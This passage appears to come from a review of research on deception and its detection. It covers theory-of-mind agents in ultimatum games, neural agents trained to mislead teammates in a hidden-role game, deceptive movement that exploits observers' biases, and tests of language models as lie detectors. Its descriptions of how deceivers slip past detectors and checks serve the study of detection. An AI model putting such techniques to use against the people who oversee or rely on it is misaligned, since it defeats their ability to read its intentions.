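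A particular observer may still read a particular deceiver correctly. The receiver in the ultimatum game failed because its list contained only three senders, and its designers could have added a fourth. Suppose the fourth sender offers 0.5 first and then either 0.1 or 0.2, with equal probability. The receiver assigns this sender a prior of 0.05 and the random sender 0.95, with the other two left out for simplicity. If the offers are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability of the fourth sender rises to 37%, then 76%, then 95%.

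This entry, like the one for the random sender, describes a pattern of offers. It contains no beliefs about beliefs, so a receiver at depth 0 can use it to identify this deceiver without understanding why anyone would make such offers.

Alon and colleagues assume that the receiver knows every type of simple sender, and they leave uncertainty about this list of types to future work. They note that in earlier work by Oey and colleagues, the agents know that others may deceive them and so can judge whether someone is lying. An agent can also fail to recognise opponents that are much shallower than itself, even though it is able to model them, because an agent at depth k considers only opponents at depth k − 1. Alon and colleagues suggest letting it consider every depth below its own.

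The logical problem returns if the deceiver finds out about the fourth entry. A sender that simulates the receiver with all four entries can look for a series of offers that matches none of them, or that matches the random sender better. But it now has fewer profitable series to choose from. A receiver with a longer list might still lose to this sender, but by less, and it would catch any deceiver that had prepared for the old list.

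A third limit applies however many layers of belief an observer represents. When a pretender's display is exactly as likely as an honest person's, even an observer with a complete list cannot raise the probability that he is pretending above the ceiling of 9.5%. Representing many layers may help the observer work out who has a reason to pretend, and so set the prior, but the observer will still learn nothing from behavior that is identical in both cases.

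### Observers that learn from experience

An observer that learns from data faces the same limit if honest customers and liars send the same messages, even though it doesn't rely on a designer's list of strategies, which could be incomplete.

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) studies observers of this kind. Its agents are neural networks that learn by playing and do not explicitly use Bayes' rule to estimate each player's role. In the game, four blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green soldier harvests trees. Only the red soldier can see which team the others are on. The soldiers cannot talk, so the blue soldiers have to work out whom to trust from how the others move and shoot.

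In half of the training runs, red earned a bonus for misleading the others. To calculate it, red's network estimated what each onlooker believed about red's role and how likely each role would be to take the action red was considering:

ρ = P(action | true role) ÷ P(action)

The denominator is an average over the three roles, weighted by the onlooker's current beliefs. If ρ is 3, a Bayesian onlooker who sees the action triples the probability it gives to red's true role, and if ρ is one-third, it cuts that probability to a third. The bonus before scaling is −log ρ, which is about −1.1 when ρ is 3 and +1.1 when ρ is one-third. Red therefore earned more by making its true role seem less likely, as the pretender in the square does. It lost nothing by acting openly when it believed that nobody would see or understand the action, and it gained little by misleading someone who already knew its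 role.

By the end of training, blue gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red earned the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. A blue player who guessed only from the number of players on each team would have scored 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive opponents left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. Their data are too noisy to establish this, because there were only four runs of each kind and 0.659 lies within both margins of error (0.08 and 0.07).

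The direction of the result is still interesting because blue showed no sign of doing better than guessing, even with two advantages that the receiver in the ultimatum game lacked. The true role was always one of the three blue considered, and blue trained against the deceivers for a long time.

Misleading blue about roles did it little harm. Red's average score improved from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale where −10 is a loss and 10 a win, so red still lost most of the time. Blue took longer to learn to win against deceptive opponents but did about equally well in the end. By the standard of Alon and colleagues, these deceivers clearly had a motive and probably gave blue false beliefs, but they barely met the condition that the victim suffer a loss.

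The green player also became harder to read, although it received no bonus for deceiving anyone. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pass for green, blue then became hostile to any player that looked green, and green had to look like something else to survive. If they are right, deceivers can also make an observer worse at reading honest players, because honest players change their behavior to avoid suspicion.

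### Misleading an observer who sees everything

Deceivers in these games exploit what the observer cannot know. Researchers in goal recognition, who develop programs that infer an agent's goal from its actions, have also studied deception in settings where the observer sees every move and the true goal is among those the observer considers.

The usual method is a close relative of inverse planning. For each goal, the program finds the cheapest route that includes all the observed steps and compares it with the cheapest route overall. The more the observed steps add to the cost, the less probable the goal:

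P(goal | observations) ∝ exp(−β × added cost) × P(goal)

Against this method, deception has a limit. Masters and Sardina showed that within a certain distance of the real goal, that goal is bound to be the most probable. For a walker who wants exit B, the distance is:

radius = (distance from B to A + distance from start to B − distance from start to A) ÷ 2

If each exit is 10 steps from the start and 10 steps from the other exit, the radius is 5 steps. The walker can keep A at least as probable as B only until he is 5 steps from B.

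Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, argue that this limit holds only for an ideal observer, and that a deceiver should plan for a human one. They count a series of observations as deceptive if it leaves the real goal no more probable than some other goal. This definition requires no motive to deceive and no loss to the observer, so someone who doesn't know the way could satisfy it. Their model gives the observer three human weaknesses.

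The first is confirmation bias. After each step, the observer's probabilities become its new priors, and β becomes a measure of its confidence. β is 1 if the latest step leads straight towards the goal the observer already favours, which gives the evidence full weight, but falls towards zero if the step leads elsewhere, so the observer nearly ignores it. In one example, an agent zigzags between goals 3 and 1 and then arrives at goal 2, its real goal all along. The table compares the biased observer with an ordinary one.

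| Observations so far | Ordinary: goal 3 | Ordinary: goal 2 | Biased: goal 3 | Biased: goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Agent at goal 2 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

When the agent is standing on goal 2, the biased observer still assigns a 96% probability to goal 3 being the agent's goal. This is partly because the formula counts the same evidence repeatedly. At every step, it scores the whole remembered route and multiplies the result by a prior that already reflects most of that route. The observer in the square would avoid this mistake because it used each step only once. Masters and colleagues regard updating the priors as the more careful treatment, but accept that it may be an error typical of people. They cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues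 in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too early, and kept to it after the evidence had turned against it.

The second weakness is selective attention. When several things happen at once, the observer in this model remembers only one of them. It chooses the event with the highest product of magnitude (an explosion has more than a cough) and relevance (how well the event fits an efficient route to one of the known goals). A deceiver can exploit this by arranging two events at each moment, one on its real, roundabout route and one on a false, direct route. In an example from Masters and colleagues, the false events have a relevance of 1 each time, while the first two real ones have 0.80 and 0.60. The observer remembers only the false route, even if both events have the same magnitude. They compare this to a magic trick, in which the audience follows one story while the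 magician carries out another.

The third is memory decay, in which each remembered event fades at every step until the observer forgets it, usually starting with the oldest. An observer that has forgotten where the agent started will judge the route from the earliest point it remembers. It may then mistake a detour for an efficient route and expect the wrong goal.

Masters and colleagues worked out these effects in examples but did not test them on people. A machine that records every event and uses each one once would have none of the three weaknesses, but a machine that learns to agree with human onlookers may acquire them.

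### Testing misleading movement on people

In 2014, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa distinguished ambiguous, switching and exaggerated plans for misleading robot movement. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, tested a different set of plans on 30 people, each of whom watched 15 short videos. The videos showed warehouse robots that might be stealing boxes, hospital robots that might damage an MRI machine, or deliveries of chemicals that would be dangerous in certain combinations.

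In the videos, the agents approached dangerous goals in four ways. Some went directly. Others loitered, going directly until they were near the goal and then moving at random. A third group used obfuscation, keeping a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally probable for as long as possible. A fourth group used what the researchers call deception, following a procedure named after the detective in films who stops to tie his shoe. Each agent covered half the distance to its real goal, picked a random place that wasn't a goal, and went straight there as if that were its destination. It repeated this until it came within the radius where its goal would be obvious. A fifth group went directly to a safe goal.

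Participants could press "Suspicious" and then "Stop", or press "Safe" to end the video.

| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Marked safe | Steps before suspicion | Distance from danger at suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to safe goal | 23% | 53% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct to dangerous goal | 92% | 6% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87% | 9% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 9% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
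| Deception | 88% | 12% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

The deceptive agents went unsuspected for nearly twice as many steps as the agents that went directly to a dangerous goal. Their longer routes partly explain this, but the pattern remained when Masters and colleagues adjusted for plan length. The deceptive agents also got about three steps closer to the danger, but participants eventually caught almost as many of them as of the direct agents.

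The researchers gave participants good reason to be suspicious. They said that the agents knew someone might be watching, and asked participants to look for threats. For the robots, they added that saboteurs might have tampered with some. In terms of the square, this puts the pretender on the list with a high prior. People not expecting sabotage would probably catch fewer deceivers, but they might also suspect fewer harmless agents. These participants marked nearly a quarter of the harmless agents as suspicious.

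The warehouse also had something like the one-way gate. Its robots could push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner would stay there. A robot that pushed a box towards one goal could therefore put the others out of reach, which made it harder for the researchers to design routes that kept its intention ambiguous. This should have made obfuscation easier to detect in the warehouse than elsewhere, but the researchers found no significant difference.

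People stayed in doubt longest about loitering agents, waiting about eight actions between marking one as suspicious and stopping it, compared with about four for deception and two to three for obfuscation. Masters and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could exploit this delay by sending one agent to loiter as a decoy while a second goes to the real goal.

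## Noticing deception without being able to explain it

The people who hesitated over the loitering agents had noticed something odd without knowing where the agents were going. Bayes' rule alone does not let an observer do this, because it only compares the explanations on the observer's list with one another. Suppose a walker in the square alternates for 20 steps, one towards A and then one towards B. The observer still gives each exit a probability of 50%. But someone heading for A would take about 16 of those steps towards it, and would take ten or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. The same is true of B. The walker is probably doing something not on the list, and the observer could work this out without knowing what it is.

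Alon and colleagues turned this into a defence for the receiver in their ultimatum game. The receiver cannot represent the deceptive sender, but it can notice that no sender it knows would behave as this one does. They give the example of a parasite that gets into an ant colony by looking like an ant. The guards may not see the difference, but the parasite will eat when an ant would be working.

### Checking the offers and the money

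The deceiver's low offers went undetected because a random sender is equally likely to produce any series of offers. But only 11 of the roughly 3.1 trillion possible series consist of a single repeated offer, so a random sender would produce one of them about once in 285 billion games. The receiver can use this fact by checking whether a series is typical of a random sender, instead of calculating the probability of that exact series.

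For a sender whose offers do not depend on what has happened before, Alon and colleagues compare how often each offer has appeared with how often it should appear:

|observed share − expected share| ≤ δ × expected share

The series is typical if this holds for every possible offer, and δ sets the tolerance. A random sender should make each of the eleven offers about 9% of the time, but in a short game the frequencies will rarely come close to that. If δ is below 1, the series fails the check when any offer never appears, and a random sender makes all eleven offers within 12 rounds in fewer than one game in a thousand. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ vary with the number of rounds played.

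A threshold sender changes its offers in response to rejections, so simple counts do not describe it well. For such senders, the receiver uses gzip, a common program for compressing files, which shrinks repetitive data more than varied data. It simulates 200 series of offers for each type of sender, compresses them, and records how much each one shrinks. It then compresses the real offers and checks whether they shrink by a similar amount:

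δ percentile of simulated ratios ≤ real compression ratio ≤ (1 − δ) percentile

The real series has to fall within the middle 80% of the simulated ones when δ is 0.1, and within the middle 40% when δ is 0.3. A larger δ therefore makes this test stricter, although it made the comparison of shares more lenient.

The receiver also checks its earnings. For each type of sender, it simulates the offers and its own responses, adds up the rewards so far, and checks whether its real total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. A larger ω makes the check stricter. This check is harder for a deceiver to get around because, even if the deceiver varies its offers to look random, it aims to keep more of the money, which leaves the receiver with less than it expected. An unexpectedly high total also fails the check, although Alon and colleagues point out that a designer could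 remove the upper limit.

After every round, the receiver updates its record of which types are still possible:

possible now = possible before AND offers typical AND total reward in range

Alon and colleagues assume that senders cannot change type partway through the game, so a type that fails either check once is ruled out for the rest of it. They also assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the checks work.

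### Refusing to deal

As long as one type remains, the receiver acts on its beliefs as before. When none is left, it stops using them and rejects every offer until the game ends, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The refusals leave both players with nothing, but the threat of them can still protect the receiver's earnings. The deceiver can simulate the receiver and see in advance what would provoke the refusals, so it changes its behaviour before the receiver has to carry out the threat.

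With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, both deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers instead of making only low ones. They eventually failed the reward check anyway. The defence cut the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. When Alon and colleagues raised δ to 0.3, the sender with the lower threshold failed the typicality check after six rounds.

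They then tried five values of δ with five of ω, and report 50 simulated games for each of the 25 combinations (20, according to a caption). They compared the receiver's earnings with a "sucker payoff" of 0.1 per round. Against the deceiver with the lower threshold, most settings gave the receiver more than that, and the best doubled it. This deceiver kept imitating a random sender and got better at it, though this lowered its own earnings somewhat. Other settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with no defence, because the deceiver could find no profitable series of offers that would get past the defence, so it let the dealing end.

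The deceiver with the higher threshold was less willing to compromise. The receiver averaged more than 0.1 against it only when δ and ω were both 0.1. At every other setting, the offers needed to pass the checks were not worth making, so the receiver soon began refusing offers and both players earned little.

### A bluffer caught by a deeper player

Alon and colleagues also tested the defence in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. There are two possible payoff tables, and the row player may know which one applies, but the column player does not. In the first table, the row player wins these amounts from the column player:

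| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the second table, left yields 0 and middle yields 4 regardless of the row, while right yields −2 for top and 2 for bottom.

Suppose the first table applies and the row player knows it. A simple row player picks top, which has the higher average payoff. The column player works out which table applies and picks middle, so neither player wins anything. A row player at depth 1 instead picks bottom to suggest that the second table applies. The column player believes this and picks left, which would lose nothing in the second table but loses 4 in the first. A column player at depth 2 expects the bluff, picks right, and wins 2 in each round. The depth-1 row player cannot represent an opponent who recognizes its bluff, so it attributes these choices to random errors.

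With the new defence, the bluffer notices that no column player it knows would keep picking right. It can use only the typicality check here, because the players do not learn their winnings until the end. Its protective policy in this game is minimax, which picks the row with the least bad worst outcome. That row is top, where the worst outcome is 0 instead of −2. The column player's best reply is middle, and both win nothing. The bluffer had itself been trying to deceive, and the protective policy made it play as an honest player would.

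### False alarms

The receiver also met senders who really were random. At the most lenient setting, with δ and ω both at 0.1, it wrongly flagged just under half of them by the end of the game. At strict settings it flagged nearly all of them. Even lenient settings reduced its average earnings from the expected 0.5 per round to about 0.4. Alon and colleagues accept that the mechanism is "overly aggressive".

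This follows largely from the design. If a series has to fall within the middle 80% of honest ones, about one honest series in five will fail. The receiver applies two such checks after every round and never reinstates a type that has failed. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows over a game, though more slowly than if the checks were independent, because a total that is in range after five rounds will probably still be in range after six.

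The receiver therefore loses about 0.1 per round against random senders at its lenient settings, and gains at most about 0.1 against the deceiver with the lower threshold. On these rough figures, the defence is worthwhile only if such deceivers are at least as common as honest random senders. A designer can reduce false alarms by simulating the types on the list, but can't use the same method to measure how many deceivers the checks would miss, because the defence is meant for deceivers that nobody has modelled.

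An alarm also shows only that the list is wrong. The walker who stops at the café just short of exit A would set one off without meaning to mislead anyone. So might a partner who makes an honest mistake or is much more generous than expected. A customer who reports three broken kettles in a year may be defrauding the shop, or faulty wiring in her kitchen may be ruining the kettles, and the checks would flag her either way. They would pass our original customer, who made one ordinary complaint, and the pretender in the square, whose steps are typical of somebody heading for A. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a good enough imitation gets through. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well the behaviour fits, so that the receiver could respond less drastically.

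### Losing trust gradually

A defence that responds by degrees appears in Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*. Their agents work as a team to cover as much of a map as possible, and tell one another what they observe. A selfish agent with access to the channel can learn to send messages that hurt the team. Before relying on a teammate's message, each agent works out what it would have done in the teammate's place, given what the teammate claims to have observed, and compares this with what the teammate did:

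gap = value of the action I would have taken − value of the action it took

If the gap exceeds a threshold, the action counts as inconsistent with the message. Every agent starts fully trusted. Each inconsistent action lowers that trust, by more if there have been many before it, and each consistent action raises it. An agent with a poor record can still regain trust, unlike a type that the receiver has ruled out.

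Piazza and Behzadan tested this with one selfish agent and three cooperative ones. The team covered about as much of the map as it did with a pre-trained message filter working at its best. That filter became ineffective once the cooperative agents changed how they wrote their messages.

The method requires the cooperative agents to follow the same policy, or at least have access to one another's, so that each knows what an honest teammate would do. An assistant handling refunds has no such standard, because honest customers differ in how they complain and how soon they give up. According to Alon and colleagues, further work by Piazza and others found that the value of a theory-of-mind defence depends on the setting. Deceivers do well when they can exploit an opponent's irrationality, learning biases, or habit of always playing the same way.

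### Seeing intentions that are not there

A deeper observer can understand a trick, so it does not have to rely on side effects to detect it, as both methods do. But it can also go wrong with honest people. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* gives an example from the market where buyers feign interest in things they do not want. A seller that understands this learns to disregard what buyers do, so its beliefs barely change after watching one. The buyer can't fool it, but it also learns little from a buyer whose interest is real.

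The opposite error is to read too much into behaviour. Alon calls this overmentalisation, drawing on *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024). Agents with greater depth were better at seeing through a bluff, but they were also prone to attribute intentions to random or harmless behaviour. Alon argues that this goes against the usual assumption that paranoid people have a weak or faulty theory of mind. Someone might instead be suspicious because she reasons too much about other people's plans.

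This problem helped motivate the receiver's checks, which let an agent stop mentalising when its predictions fail. But strict checks also make the agent suspicious of honest partners, which Alon and colleagues offer as a second possible route to paranoia. Unlike an overmentalising agent, which has a detailed but wrong explanation of its partner's intentions, a receiver with strict checks notices that its partner's behaviour doesn't match its predictions but can't explain why. Both accounts come from simulated agents, so they show how such suspicion could arise but not how often it does in patients.

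### How people judge evidence that may be staged

*Leave a trace*, by Teo, Wu and colleagues, tested whether people correct for deception by working out what a deceiver would do. In the scenario, two people live in an apartment, and one of them steals a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs on the way back. Where the crumbs fall is evidence of who took the snack, unless the thief took a detour to leave them near the other person's room.

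Their model has four characters, each of whom reasons about the one before. The naive suspect takes the shortest path. The naive detective assumes this and uses inverse planning to work out who probably left the crumbs. The sophisticated suspect expects a naive detective and chooses a path with a low cost:

cost = w × path length + (1 − w) × probability of being accused

The weight w sets how much the suspect minds walking further. The sophisticated detective assumes the suspects plan this way and reasons backwards from the crumbs.

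In the first experiment, 100 people drew paths through nine apartments. Half were fetching a snack, and the other half were stealing one, knowing that they would drop crumbs but not where. The thieves' return paths were about two tiles longer on average than the other group's. Their paths to the fridge were about the same length, as expected if only the return trip leaves evidence. The model predicted a larger difference of about four and a half tiles. GPT-4o did not take longer paths when stealing, but 72% of its responses were unusable, mostly because the paths broke rules, such as by going through walls.

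Another 100 people acted as detectives in 27 scenes and marked on a slider which person they suspected. Teo and colleagues warned half of them that the snack had been stolen and that the thief wanted to avoid leaving incriminating evidence. The warned detectives were less certain, with answers about 10 points closer to the midpoint of a slider that ran roughly 50 points to either side.

The full model predicted the warned detectives' answers well, with a correlation of 0.93. But a simple formula that used only each suspect's distance from the fridge and from the crumbs reached 0.95 with much smaller errors, and it was clearly the best model even after Teo and colleagues penalised it for having more parameters. A model in which suspects wander at random did about as well as the full one. The detectives may have tried to simulate a cunning thief but done it badly, or judged by distance and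 then hedged. Teo and colleagues suggest rearranging the rooms so that the two methods give different answers.

If the detectives did hedge, they responded to possible deception much as the receiver does, by relying less on their usual inference without replacing it with a better one. But they had been told to expect trickery, whereas the receiver has to notice it. Extra doubt helps when the crumbs are staged and hurts otherwise, and the results do not show whether it made anyone more accurate, because Teo and colleagues compared the answers with models and not with a true culprit.

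### Training a detector to explain deception

The most ambitious alternative is to teach a machine how deceivers talk and what they want others to believe. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simplified version of Avalon, a party game. Two of the five players are secretly evil, and each knows who the other is. Small teams go on quests, an evil team member can secretly make a quest fail, and everyone then discusses who is to blame. One good player, the investigator, tries to name both evil players.

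Saad and colleagues drew on communication theory to list 37 tactics, sorted by how the speaker treats the truth and what the speaker wants from the group. The tactics include outright lies, cherry-picking, vague filler and "truthful misdirection", which would cover Mary's answer about her former boyfriend's illness. They had language models write the discussions for nearly all of 250 games, giving each player a tactic and a level of skill. The language models also wrote the investigator's reasoning after each round. For every other player, this reasoning covers how the evidence fits if the player is good and if the player is evil, how suspicious the investigator is of them, and what they probably believe. For strong suspects, it also covers what they want the investigator to believe.

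The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. A correct answer had to name both evil players and nobody else. Guessing would be right one time in six.

| Detector | Games solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B with the same prompt, untrained | 12 |

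With so few games, a lead of two means little, and Saad and colleagues trained the best version only once. That version learned to label the other players' tactics as well as to reason about their minds. It averaged 72%, compared with 64% for versions that learned only the reasoning, using the same scoring. The game's design may explain this difference, so the result may not support communication theory. In the generated discussions, unlike in real conversation, only evil players use opportunistic or adversarial tactics and only good players use cooperative ones, so a detector that recognises a tactic has often already identified the player's side.

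Saad and colleagues therefore also tried their detectors on 20 games between people. Every trained version picked out evil players round by round better than the untrained model did, with F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.43 to 0.46. Their final verdicts improved much less reliably. The version that had solved 18 of the 25 generated games solved 7 of the 20 human ones. Before training, the same model solved 4 with that prompt and 8 with the other, so changing the prompt's wording helped it more than training did.

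Also, in both sets of games, the detector doesn't have to decide whether anyone is deceptive at all, as the receiver does. An investigator in Avalon knows that exactly two of the other players are evil, so it only has to rank them by suspicion. None of the games has only honest players, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the investigator would accuse someone in such a game.

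## How well language models detect lies and hidden feelings

The investigator in Avalon knew that two of the other players were evil. Psychologists who study lie detection usually set the proportion of lies too. They show people statements by strangers, half of which are lies, and ask them to judge each one. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

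Hardly anyone seems to be unusually good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual score was about 75%, no higher than the best score guessing would have produced. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

### Believing by default

Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that people believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, or about 57% of all statements. Since only half were true, people showed a truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people are honest most of the time and that listeners believe them unless something makes them suspicious. His colleague David Markowitz adds, in Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, that doubting everybody would take a lot of effort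 and strain relationships.

Believing people is sensible when most of them are honest, but it looks like a weakness in an experiment where half the statements are lies. Levine and Serota (2025), in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. Among the shop's 1,000 customers, judges with the average scores would catch about 24 of the 50 liars but believe only about 580 of the 950 honest customers. These judges have a truth bias in the laboratory, but they would be far too suspicious for the shop. Real staff would probably believe more customers, because they would not expect half of them to lie.

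### Why questions help more than watching

People may be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested both explanations. It found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, which can lead them to distrust honest people who are awkward. But even better observers would be limited, because most signs of lying are faint and unreliable. Earlier research put the best accuracy that anyone could reach by combining them at about 68%.

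What a person says can be more useful for detecting lies than how she says it, especially if someone asks her the right questions. One method, the verifiability approach, assumes that honest people offer details others could check and that liars avoid them. Suppose the shop asks our customer when the kettle failed and whether anyone else saw it. An honest customer might mention the neighbour who tried it with her. A liar could invent a neighbour, but the shop might ask for his number. The question helps because answering it in full is harder for a liar than for an honest person. A trembling voice doesn't separate them in this way, since honest people are also nervous when they are accused.

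Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) summarise the accuracy of such methods in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. Looking only for verifiable details is about 60% accurate. Systematic coding, in which trained people score several features of an account's content at once, is about 70% accurate. Interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews, though Levine and others have disputed the evidence for this approach. According to truth-default theory, outside evidence and confessions are more reliable, but an observer can't get either just by watching.

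### Asking a language model for a verdict

The simplest way to use a language model as a lie detector is to show it a statement and ask whether the speaker is lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and recordings of people in 12 studies. They varied the length and type of conversation, the share of liars, and whether the model got video or only sound. They also gave the model personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, but these made no meaningful difference to its accuracy.

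Gemini did best on statements about friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and judged 71.7% of the speakers honest. When people denied cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. On interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

A model that strongly tends to accuse people of lying can have very low accuracy, so a score of 15.9% doesn't necessarily mean it has the signs of lying backwards. Higley reports that in one of the studies, Gemini recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. A model with those rates would be right 53% of the time if half the people were lying, but only 23% of the time if one in twenty were, even though its ability to tell lies from truths would be the same.

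The same researchers have since tested models newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 verdicts from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 written statements. In each run, they gave the model the core principles of one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs they added relevant passages from that theory's literature. The passages did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge a statement truthful.

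The choice of theory did affect how often the models believed people. They judged 88% of the statements true with truth-default theory but only 32% with the verifiability approach, while average accuracy was between 51% and 59% for all seven theories. The table shows the effect on one set of interviews, in which 94 students truthfully denied cheating in a trivia game and 18 lied about it. These figures are averages over the four models, without the extra passages.

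| Theory in the prompt | Honest students believed | Liars caught | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default: most people are honest | 85% | 17% | 74% |
| Details and complications: honest accounts are richer | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| Leakage: hidden emotions slip out | 25% | 76% | 33% |
| Interpersonal deception: liars adapt to the listener | 25% | 69% | 32% |

A judge who believed a random 85% of the students, without reading the interviews, would believe about 85% of the honest ones and catch about 15% of the liars. Those two percentages add up to about 100 however many students a random judge believes. In every row of the table, the same two percentages add up to between 94 and 102, so none of these prompts helped the models tell the liars from the honest students. Truth-default theory had by far the highest total score only because most of the students were honest, and believing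 all of them would have scored 84%.

Markowitz and Levine conclude that when the models had little evidence, a theory gave them a rule for deciding but did not help them find more evidence. Hotel reviews were a partial exception, because models prompted to look for details and complications recognised about 70% of both genuine and fake reviews. Theories about emotions and nervous behaviour were at a disadvantage throughout because the models saw only text.

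The models judged interviews that people had already conducted, so these tests don't show whether a language model could detect lies by asking good questions itself. One of the five sets included the interviewer's side of the conversation, but only 5 of its 67 interviewees had lied, too few to show much about catching liars.

### Reasoning models and the wording of the question

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) compared three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary models from the same companies. It also tested two other models. Each of the eight models judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts, which gave 4,800 verdicts.

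On average, the reasoning models in the three pairs classified 59% of the reviews as genuine, compared with 71% for the ordinary models. Barkett and colleagues describe 59% as still above the human level, but it is only just above the 57% implied by Bond and DePaulo's results, and two of the three reasoning models were below 57%. The third, DeepSeek's R1, classified 79% as genuine, compared with 55% for V3, DeepSeek's ordinary model.

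The first prompt only asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The second began by saying that the text might be deceptive or truthful. The table shows how much this small change mattered.

| Model | Judged true, first prompt | Judged true, second prompt | Correct, first prompt | Correct, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
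| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 58.5% |
| R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 52.5% | 61.0% |
| V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 50.5% |

Given a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from classifying two-thirds of the reviews as genuine to classifying fewer than a third that way, and its accuracy dropped by ten points. The same hint made o3 and R1 more accurate. A shop that tested an assistant with one prompt and then changed the wording could therefore end up with a very different detector.

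Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts a habit of believing, but they accept that their results do not establish the cause. The results for R1 and o4-mini are hard to reconcile with that explanation. o4-mini, a reasoning model that they tested outside the pairs, recognised only 7% of the fake reviews under the first prompt, and 32% when they told it in a third prompt that half the texts were deceptive. All of these models may also have seen the reviews during training, since researchers published them in 2011. Barkett and colleagues think this had a negligible effect, but they did not measure it.

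### Training a classifier on known lies

Researchers can ask a general model whether a statement is a lie, or they can train a classifier on statements they have already labelled as true or false. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the lies in that collection. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 121 clips from real trials, 320 statements about friends and 1,600 hotel reviews. About half of each set was deceptive. The trained models included RoBERTa, a small language model from before the era of chatbots.

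| Method | Trials | Friends | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text, shown a few labelled examples | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| RoBERTa, text, trained on the collection | 76% | 68% | 88% |
| Trained network, text with sound and video | 83% | 60% | not applicable |
| Qwen2VL, text with video, simply asked | 64% | 53% | not applicable |

Training made the models much better at detecting lies about friends and in hotel reviews. On clips from court trials, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than RoBERTa, but the set is so small that the difference is only about four clips. Miah and colleagues also report that large language models trained for the task did best of all on text.

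Adding pictures and sound did little to improve accuracy when researchers simply asked the models for a verdict. With only the video, Qwen2VL and a second video model scored between 50% and 52% on both trials and statements about friends. Audio models reached about 67% on trials but did no better than guessing on statements about friends. Asking a model to explain its verdict did not reliably improve its accuracy either.

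The high scores on trials may be misleading because the labels came from the verdicts. The researchers counted a defendant's statement as a lie if the court convicted him and as the truth if it acquitted or exonerated him. A model could therefore score well by detecting whatever made defendants seem guilty to the court. Using onlookers' judgments as ground truth has the same weakness, although the courts also had evidence.

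The hotel reviews have a different problem, because a classifier may partly be detecting where a review came from. Loconte and colleagues point out that the genuine positive reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, while the fakes came from people paid to write them on a crowdsourcing site. More than a quarter of the reports in their survey used this set of reviews.

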